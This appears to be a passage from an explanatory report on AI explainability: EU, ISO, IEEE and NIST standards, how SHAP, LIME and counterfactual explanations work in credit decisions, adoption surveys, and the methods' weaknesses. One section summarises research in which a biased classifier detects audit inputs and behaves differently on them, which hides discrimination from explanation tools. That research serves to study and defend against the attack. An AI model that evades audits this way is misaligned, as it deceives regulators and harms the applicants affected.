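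A stronger defence comes from cases in which explanations exposed a model's faults. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, studied models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays but performed much worse when tested on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps and related methods helped to explain this drop by showing that the models relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs.

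Ghassemi and her co-authors accept this use of explanations by developers and auditors. An auditor can study hundreds of maps, form a hypothesis and test it by removing the markers, while a doctor has only one map and little time. The disagreement is about whether explanations help doctors with individual patients, and the trials so far support the critics, at least for heat maps. Validation also has limits, because a study at ten clinics may not predict how a device will perform at an eleventh with different cameras or patients, so it has to continue after the device goes on sale.

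The FDA is considering an approach close to the critics' for devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper sets no requirements, as the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many of these devices run on another company's model, with little information about its training data or design. The agency suggests assessing the devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, first with benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, and then with evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions.

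Both stages assess a device by its behaviour. Findings about its internals could in principle supplement these assessments, but Lan and colleagues argue that they go largely unused in medical AI because the people who would rely on them cannot certify their validity. For a company seeking authorisation, a clinical study is a safer investment than research into the device's internals.

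## Technical standards for explainability and transparency

To be authorised, IDx-DR, the software that screens for diabetic eye disease, had to beat accuracy targets set in advance. None of the rules described so far sets such a target for explanations. Legislators usually leave these details to technical standards, which are voluntary and written by committees of experts.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

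In the EU, a standard for high-risk AI systems begins with a request from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the draft. Its members come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not take part in the drafting. After public consultation and publication, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the AI Act and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

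Citation gives the standard its legal effect, called a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities must presume that a system built to a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A provider can also demonstrate compliance without following the standard.

This could settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as whether a loan officer must be able to learn why a particular applicant scored 52. If a cited standard required only a chart of past default rates at each score, a bank that supplied the chart would be presumed to comply. A supervisor who thought loan officers needed more would have to show that the chart was not enough.

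The presumption of conformity covers the Act's requirements for the system itself, including interpretable outputs and human oversight, but not the affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86. A lender therefore could not defend an uninformative letter of explanation by pointing to a cited standard.

### The unfinished European drafts

The European Commission made its first standardisation request in May 2023, before the Act was final. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission replaced the request in June 2025. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including transparency and human oversight. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision.

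CEN and CENELEC had still not finished the standards in October 2025, when they adopted emergency measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The organisations also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

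According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly so that standards and guidelines could be ready first.

By late November 2026, only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, appears to have reached the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, so it will not settle what a loan officer should be able to learn about a score.

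A single draft still covered transparency and human oversight in March 2026, when Serbia's standards institute, ISS, listed them together in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The committee has since separated them. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the human-oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, in August, and the German consultation closed on 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the transparency draft as Part 2 of the same series, but a DIN project page gives that number to accuracy and robustness. Neither page gives a consultation date for a transparency draft. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it.

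The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives some idea of what the human-oversight standard will require. Roughly one of the main clause's 13 or so pages concerns the interpretation of outputs, covering support for the people assigned to oversee the system and their training materials. One page leaves little room to prescribe an explanation method in detail, let alone a way to measure faithfulness. Another part of the draft concerns testing for automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice uncritically.

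Reading the draft itself costs at least €105.20, paid to DIN. The CJEU held in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request, but people may have to apply for access. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are drafted, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

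### What the international documents contain

CEN and CENELEC may base their standards on international ones if these fit the Act's purpose. DIN records that they have already adopted ISO/IEC 12792, a "transparency taxonomy" published in 2025. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity. According to DIN's *Information technology*, the taxonomy explains what different items of information about an AI system mean and how they serve different audiences. Two companies selling credit models could use it to describe their training data under the same headings, which would make the products easier to compare, but it would not determine how much they disclose.

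ISO/IEC TS 6254, also from 2025, deals directly with explainability and interpretability. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. It describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives, for audiences from end users to policymakers. Because it offers guidance, it sets no threshold that a system must meet. A bank might use it to choose one method for loan officers and another for the team that validates the model.

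IEEE 7001, published in 2021 by a professional body for engineers, comes closer to a test. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5, separately for each of several audiences, including users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. The user has a manual with general principles and example scenarios.
2. The user can also rehearse with interactive training material.
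3. The user can ask why the system just did something and get a brief answer.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

An assessor can usually establish whether a system has one of these functions, but that does not show whether the system's answers are true. IEEE's definition of transparency requires honest information, but a language model that invents a plausible reason on request would still appear to have the function described at level 3.

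The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips et al., 2021, NIST IR 8312) proposes that a system should give reasons for its outputs or processes, that the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons should be accurate. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The principles are separable by design, so a system that gives a false reason satisfies the first principle but fails the third.

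NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. Telling a loan officer that one in twelve applicants with a score of 52 defaulted would contribute to interpretability under this definition. AI researchers use the terms in nearly the opposite way, since they call the study of mechanisms "mechanistic interpretability".

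The table compares the definitions. ISO/IEC 22989 is the general AI vocabulary on which the two ISO documents draw.

| Document | Term | Meaning, in brief | Possible without examining internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, for TS 6254 | Explainability | The system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand | Yes, by varying inputs |
| ISO/IEC 22989, for 12792 | Transparency | Relevant people have appropriate information about the system | Yes, mostly through documentation |
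| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | People receive honest, meaningful information relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour | Yes, if tests on inputs and outputs can establish the causes |
| NIST IR 8312 | Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for an output, or the system's process | Yes for the reason; doubtful for the process |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation | Not on a literal reading, for a neural network |
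| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Interpretability | The meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose | Yes |

NIST does not apply its definition of explainability literally. It suggests that organisations can manage a lack of explainability by describing how the system works at a level that suits the audience. The framework's online companion, the Playbook, also suggests feature importance as one way to explain a system. An organisation could do both without identifying any computation inside a neural network.

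### What an auditor would have to measure

Of these provisions, NIST's principle of explanation accuracy comes closest to requiring faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, since a bank's model can correctly reject an applicant even when the bank gives inaccurate reasons for the rejection. They also note that decision accuracy has established measures, while researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

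Suppose a bank's gradient-boosted model has refused 1,000 applicants, and the bank has sent each one a notice giving one main reason. An auditor checking these notices first has to decide what they claim. NIST's wording, "and/or", allows an explanation to reflect either the reason for the output or the system's process. The auditor can test a claim about the reason by changing inputs and rerunning the model, but testing a claim about the process would require tracing hundreds of decision trees. The bank will naturally prefer that its notices be read as claims about the reason.

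For each applicant, the auditor replaces the value of the factor named in the notice with the average value among approved applicants and records how much the score changes. The auditor then does the same for every other factor, one at a time. A notice passes if no other factor changes the score more, and 870 of the 1,000 notices pass.

That result depends on choices that NIST leaves to the auditor. If the auditor used the average among all applicants as the replacement value, some notices that had failed would pass and some that had passed would fail. Changing factors in pairs could alter the count again. The auditor could also keep the named factor and reset everything else, but Shanklin and colleagues proved that this test can contradict the first.

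NIST sets no threshold, so even if everyone agreed on the test, they could not tell whether 87% is good enough. NIST also does not require the auditor to break the result down by group. An overall result of 87% could mean that 820 of the 900 applicants with ordinary credit files received an accurate reason, but only 50 of the 100 with very short files did. The auditor could report the 87% without revealing that half the notices in the second group were wrong.

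NIST also accepts that a short explanation for a layperson may omit details an expert would need. This is sensible, but it makes errors harder to identify. If a notice leaves out a second factor that lowered an applicant's score almost as much as the one it lists, the bank can call the omission a simplification, while the applicant may consider it a mistake.

Later guidance does not fill these gaps. The Playbook recommends testing explanations for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness, but sets no metric or minimum score for any of them. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that the explainability gained from current methods can hardly be quantified. They recommend that lawmakers consider requiring standardised metrics in any law that adopts explainable AI.

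The European Commission's request says that standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods of testing "where applicable", but it does not set this requirement specifically for explanations. It is more demanding on accuracy, where providers must choose, declare and reliably measure metrics, and the standards must themselves supply metrics for certain systems where this is justified. Its specific instructions on transparency and human oversight essentially just require the standards to cover every element of the relevant articles of the Act. JTC 21 could still add a measure of faithfulness, but it would first have to choose between tests that give conflicting results. A poor choice might be worse than having no measure, since providers would tune their explanations to pass the test.

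### Room for new methods

NIST, IEEE and ISO do not require SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method. The Commission describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", and asks that they cover at least a range of technical options for manufacturers to choose from. In principle, a bank could comply by using an inherently interpretable scorecard, a post-hoc explanation or a method developed in the future.

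The Commission's definition of the state of the art limits this neutrality. Standards have to take account of the state of the art, which the request defines as consolidated findings that people in the field accept as good practice. It "does not necessarily imply" the latest research if that research is still experimental or technically immature. This reasonably protects companies from having to use unproven techniques, but it favours methods that are already widespread. JTC 21 would have little reason to include a technique as new as the study of a language model's internals in a standard.

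Standards are also slow to change. Almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request and the first citation in the Official Journal. If a cited standard gave today's tools as examples, providers would have good reason to copy them, and the examples could remain in the standard after research no longer supported them.

JTC 21 could avoid this by specifying a result instead of a tool. A standard might require that loan officers catch a stated share of errors planted among a system's outputs, and leave the provider to find an explanation that helps them do it. Such a requirement would fit naturally in the human-oversight draft's clause on testing for automation bias. The test would measure whether explanations help people notice mistakes, but an explanation could pass without being faithful to the model.

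## How SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations work

Neither the law nor the technical standards specify how a bank should find the reasons behind a refusal. For models without a scorecard's table of points, the best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

### One refusal, eight predictions

In an invented example, a bank's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from the share of available credit already in use (utilisation, U), the number of payments missed in the past year (M) and income (I). The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. One applicant uses 90% of her credit, has missed two payments and earns $28,000. Her predicted risk is 46%, so the bank refuses her.

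To find out why, the bank compares her with a typical approved applicant, who uses 30% of his credit, has missed no payments and earns $45,000. His predicted risk is 10%. The bank then runs the model on applications that mix her values with his. Features with her values count as known, and those filled in with his count as unknown.

| Known features | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| U | 22% |
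| M | 20% |
| I | 14% |
| U and M | 40% |
| U and I | 26% |
| M and I | 24% |
| U, M and I | 46% |

Her utilisation alone adds 12 points and her missed payments alone add 10, but together they add 30. The other 8 points come from the combination, and a method that gives each feature a single number has to divide them between the two somehow.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to approximate a complex model near one case with a simple model that people can read. It has four steps:

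1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off some of its features at random. In a text this means deleting words, and in a loan application it can mean filling in someone else's values.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum with few terms, to these outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

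The simple model is the one that minimises this objective:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the bank's model, x is the application, and g is a candidate from the set G of simple models. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

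Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features the copy keeps. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weights shrink with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of features, K, instead of penalizing complexity gradually. K can be as high as the audience can handle.

With three features there are only eight possible copies, so the bank can use them all. If each switched feature halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting sum is

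risk ≈ 5.3 + 18.2·U + 16.2·M + 4.9·I

where each letter is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is not. Utilisation comes first, followed by missed payments and income. For the refused applicant the sum gives 44.6%, slightly below the model's 46%, because a plain sum cannot represent the extra risk from combining high utilisation with missed payments. The coefficients also depend on σ. If each switched feature cut the weight to a tenth instead of a half, the figure for utilisation would be 20.9.

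Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would probably have failed on posts from other sources. Explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one from a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

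### SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. Several researchers applied his idea to predictive models before Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed it into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the model's features as the members and assigns each a share of the difference between the prediction when every feature is known and the prediction when none is.

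Suppose the bank reveals the refused applicant's features one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Utilisation adds 12 points if it comes first but 22 if it comes last. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

| Order | U adds | M adds | I adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, M, I | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| U, I, M | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| M, U, I | 20 | 10 | 6 |
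| M, I, U | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| I, U, M | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| I, M, U | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 16.7 | 14.7 | 4.7 |

Before rounding, the averages sum to 36, the gap between 10% and 46%. Utilisation gets the 12 points it adds alone, half of the 8 points that arise only in combination with missed payments, and a third of the 2 further points that appear only when all three features are known.

The general formula is

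φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For utilisation the formula gives 12/3 + 20/6 + 12/6 + 22/3, or 16.7.

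Lundberg and Lee defend this way of dividing the points with a theorem. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The shares and the starting value add up to the model's output, as 10 and 36 do here. The LIME sum, at 44.6%, does not have this property.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
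- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its share cannot fall.

Some older methods lack consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small models of disease risk. The first raises its estimate only if a patient has both a fever and a cough, while the second also raises it for a cough alone. An earlier method for explaining trees gave the cough less credit in the second model, even though the cough had more effect there.

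Lundberg and colleagues told 34 people that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80 because of a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. But an equal split was the obvious choice because the two symptoms played identical roles. The result is therefore little evidence that people would accept how Shapley values divide a credit score among the many factors in a complicated file.

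### What an unknown feature means

The theorem determines how to divide the points once v(S) is settled, but v(S) depends on what replaces the unknown inputs. Someone has to choose these values because most models cannot run with a blank input. The example used the values of a single approved applicant, while the two main alternatives average over many people.

An interventional expectation keeps the known values and fills in the rest from randomly chosen people, ignoring any connection between the two:

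v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, X′) ]

Here xₛ stands for the applicant's known values and X′ for another person's values of the remaining features. A conditional expectation averages only over people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

Suppose the bank knows the applicant's utilisation but not her income. The interventional method draws incomes from everyone in the data, while the conditional method draws them only from people who also use 90% of their credit, and who probably earn less than average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two value functions agree only if the features are independent, which is rarely true of a credit file.

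Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but often assumed that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which turns it into the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version should replace the original definition, which they considered wrong.

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the conditional explanation, it received some of the credit because it is correlated with the inputs.

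Chen and colleagues concluded that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a refused borrower, they favoured the interventional version. They trained a linear model on loans from LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change that comes from setting that feature to its average. In a second experiment, they tried to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The conditional version did better in this case because the aim was to learn about the data rather than about one model.

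The law on refusal notices supports the same conclusion as the loan experiment, because the reasons given must be factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. A notice based on conditional values could list a factor that the model did not use. A validator might still want conditional values, because they can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic the bank has excluded, such as ethnicity.

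Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because the bank has to estimate how the features depend on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests TabPFN for this, a model trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. The true Shapley values are unknown for the study's five real datasets, so the researchers could compare the methods there only by an indirect measure of error.

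### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of known features. Three features have 8 combinations, but thirty have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP makes the problem manageable by treating it as a regression, much like LIME but with different weights. A combination with k known features out of n gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

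where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. When no feature or every feature is known, the formula divides by zero and the weight becomes infinite. This forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly at both ends, at 10% and 46% in the example. The other six combinations all get a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 16.7, 14.7 and 4.7. KernelSHAP is in effect a version of LIME in which a theorem, instead of the user's judgment, determines the weights.

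When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples only some of their combinations, so its results are estimates. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that a single run does not show how much these estimates might vary. In that paper's comparison on three datasets, repeating the estimate 100 times at the largest feasible sample sizes took between 123 and 351 seconds. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), KernelSHAP took 610 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 seconds for a model trained to estimate its own Shapley values. This comparison included only datasets with few features because KernelSHAP would have required too much computation on the others.

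Lundberg, Erion and Lee designed TreeSHAP for models made of decision trees, including gradient-boosted ones. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every combination of known features would take time proportional to T·L·2ⁿ, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and n is the number of features. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once, tracking what proportion of the combinations reaches each leaf. This takes time proportional to T·L·D², where D is the maximum tree depth.

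In a test with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TreeSHAP explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular gradient boosting packages, include it. A bank can therefore explain its model's prediction for every application it receives, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows how to combine such explanations into a picture of the whole model. A validator could plot utilisation's share for every applicant to see the level at which utilisation starts to count heavily.

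TreeSHAP needs the trees themselves, with their thresholds and leaf values, while KernelSHAP only needs the model's answers. Both produce one number per feature.

### From shares to reasons

To write a refusal notice, the bank sorts the shares and puts the largest into words:

> We refused your application mainly because you are using a high proportion of your available credit and because you missed payments in the past year.

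Income accounts for only 4.7 of the 36 points, so the bank might leave it out or list it third. Measuring risk in log-odds, as Shanklin and colleagues do, would give shares of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.28. The order is the same here, but the change of scale could alter it with other figures.

Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed such a procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). As in the example, they compare the refused applicant with an approved profile. They group related inputs into factors, such as credit history, that the bank can name in a notice, and then divide the difference in score among those factors. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

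*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the Shapley value of a group of features does not generally equal the sum of its members' values. A bank therefore can't just add up the output of TreeSHAP, and has to calculate the group values by treating each group as a single feature. Even then, the group with the largest share is only the leading candidate for a reason to give the applicant. If a group covering card use comes first, the bank still has to decide whether to tell her that her utilisation is high, her balance is high or her credit limit is low. Shapley's rule doesn't determine which of these to choose, or which approved applicants to compare her with.

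### Counterfactual explanations

The eight predictions already contain a counterfactual. If the refused applicant had used 30% of her credit and everything else had stayed the same, her predicted risk would have been 24%, below the bank's limit. If she had instead missed no payments, it would have been 26%, still too high. The bank could tell her:

> If you had been using 30% of your available credit instead of 90%, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved your application.

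SHAP gives missed payments almost as large a share as utilisation, but only a change in utilisation would have secured the loan by itself. An applicant who wants to know what to do next may find the counterfactual more useful than the two ranked reasons.

With more features, or values that can take many levels, the bank needs a systematic search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give one in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*:

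x* = argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered version of it, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term is small when the model's output for x′ is close to y′, and the second is small when x′ is close to x. In practice the search starts with a low λ, which puts little weight on reaching y′, and raises λ until the output is close enough.

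They suggest measuring the distance d by adding up the changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much that feature varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the MAD is 20 percentage points for utilisation and $10,000 for income. Cutting utilisation from 90% to 30% is a distance of 60/20, or 3. Suppose the applicant could also reach a risk of 24% by cutting utilisation to 45% and raising her income by $17,000. That distance is 45/20 + 17/10, or 3.95, so the search selects the first change. This measure tends to favour changes to few features, which are easier to explain. It needs adjusting for missed payments, because if more than half of all applicants have missed none, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by it.

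Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested the search on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admissions test scores. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. At first the search returned meaningless values for race, such as −0.3, so they restricted race to the two values in the data. For both Black students in their examples, the counterfactual then changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

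There is usually more than one counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell start the search from several random points and suggest that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one, particularly if the closest involves something the person cannot change. Their search follows the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each input. This works for a neural network, but the output of a gradient-boosted model moves in steps, so a bank using one would have to search by running the model on many altered applications.

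### Why the methods suit compliance

| Method | What it needs | Models it works on | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Answers to queries | Any | Weights for a few features |
| KernelSHAP | Answers to queries | Any | A share for every feature |
| TreeSHAP | The trees | Tree-based | A share for every feature |
| Counterfactual search | Answers to queries, or gradients | Any, with a suitable search | One or more changes that would reverse the decision |

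If an explanation method only needs to query a model, a bank can use it without understanding the model's internals. The bank can replace a neural network with a gradient-boosted model and keep the same procedure for explaining refusals. It can also explain a model bought from another company, if it can run that model on altered applications. LIME's developers wanted this flexibility so that people could also use LIME on future models.

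The results also fit the documents banks have to produce. A ranked list of shares supplies the few principal reasons a US refusal notice needs, and LIME lets the bank set the list's length in advance. A counterfactual comes close to what the CJEU suggested might satisfy the GDPR, and it reveals little of the company's formula. Even the small network in the law-school example had 941 weights, which would mean nothing to a student.

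A company can automate all of this and explain each decision as it makes it. The explanations may not be reliable, however, and different methods often disagree about the same prediction.

### What firms use

Much of the evidence on how widely companies use these methods comes from the vendors that sell them. Surveys of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) are a better source. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 responding firms used AI, and 81% of those used some method of explaining it. The most common methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, at 72%, and SHAP at 64%. More than half of firms used three or more methods.

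Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses. This helps explain SHAP's popularity, since TreeSHAP is fast and exact for such models. But the survey counted a firm that ran SHAP on one model the same as a firm that ran it on fifty. It also covered uses from fraud detection to IT, so a firm might have used SHAP only to check its models and never to write to a customer. Despite these methods, only 34% of firms claimed a complete understanding of the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial one, largely because they had bought models from other companies.

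The Bank of England and the FCA published a new survey in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms surveyed used AI. The mix of firms and the questions differed from those in 2024, so part of the increase since then may not be real. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI now makes up 56% of firms' AI systems, whereas the closest category in 2024, foundation models, made up 17% of uses. Other companies supply 39% of the systems, and 53% of those that matter most to the firms.

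Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that adoption was still highest for classical machine learning, at 75%, with generative AI just behind at 71%. SHAP remains well suited to classical models. It is much less useful for a chatbot, which has no short list of inputs such as income and credit utilisation and produces a paragraph instead of a score.

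At Bank of England meetings with firms in late 2025, several participants said that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs map to its outputs, was no longer tenable for the most complex AI, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). The Bank calls this mapping a model's "inner workings", although people can study it without knowing the model's internals. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

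The AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA run with industry members, reached a similar position in its workshop on explaining generative AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a case study that relied on human oversight, adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions. The workshop defined explainability as an outcome, namely understanding decisions and knowing whether a system behaves as intended. A firm can work towards that goal without using SHAP or examining what happens inside the model.

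## Whether the standard explanation methods can be relied on

A bank can compute a SHAP explanation for each application it refuses in a fraction of a second, but the explanation may mislead applicants, regulators or the bank itself. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers described the main weaknesses of SHAP, LIME and similar methods. Researchers have since offered partial remedies and found further problems.

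### Hiding a biased model

SHAP and LIME explain a model's decisions by running it on altered copies of an application. Many of these copies look nothing like real people, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this to hide discrimination. They trained a detector to distinguish real people from altered copies, then built a classifier that used only race or gender for real people and a harmless feature for the copies. The explanations were based almost entirely on the copies, so they described rules that the classifier did not apply to real people.

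The researchers tried this on data about criminal defendants in Florida, US communities and German loan applicants. With LIME, a harmless feature replaced race or gender as the top reason in 91% to 100% of test cases. With SHAP, this happened in 84% to 100% of cases when the classifier used one harmless feature, but in only 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities when it used two. Fooling SHAP also had a drawback, because the disguised classifier agreed with the openly biased one on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

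A lender would have to carry out this attack deliberately, and its decisions would still be biased. Anyone who compared approval rates for men and women among real applicants could discover the bias without an explanation. The attack is therefore most dangerous where a regulator examines explanations instead of outcomes.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tested multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value as a possible defence. The combination withstood more accurate detectors than SHAP alone did, and once it began to fail, it got worse more gradually than LIME. But the detectors were designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, so the experiment does not show how well the combination would resist an attacker who expected it. Conditional Shapley values, which use only realistic applications, should also make the copies harder to detect, but they can give credit to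 features the model never uses.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-one had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

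The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Agreement depended heavily on the data. When a model sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. When a model classified photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The methods generally disagreed more on the data about German loan applicants, which had 20 features, than on the data about defendants, which had seven. This is discouraging for banks whose models use hundreds of features.

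In a follow-up study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

One explanation for why methods such as LIME and SHAP disagree is that they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a question of which mathematical properties one prefers. This doesn't help a bank much when it has to list two reasons on a notice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. The bank would then not have to choose between explanations, though the methods could still agree on a wrong reason.

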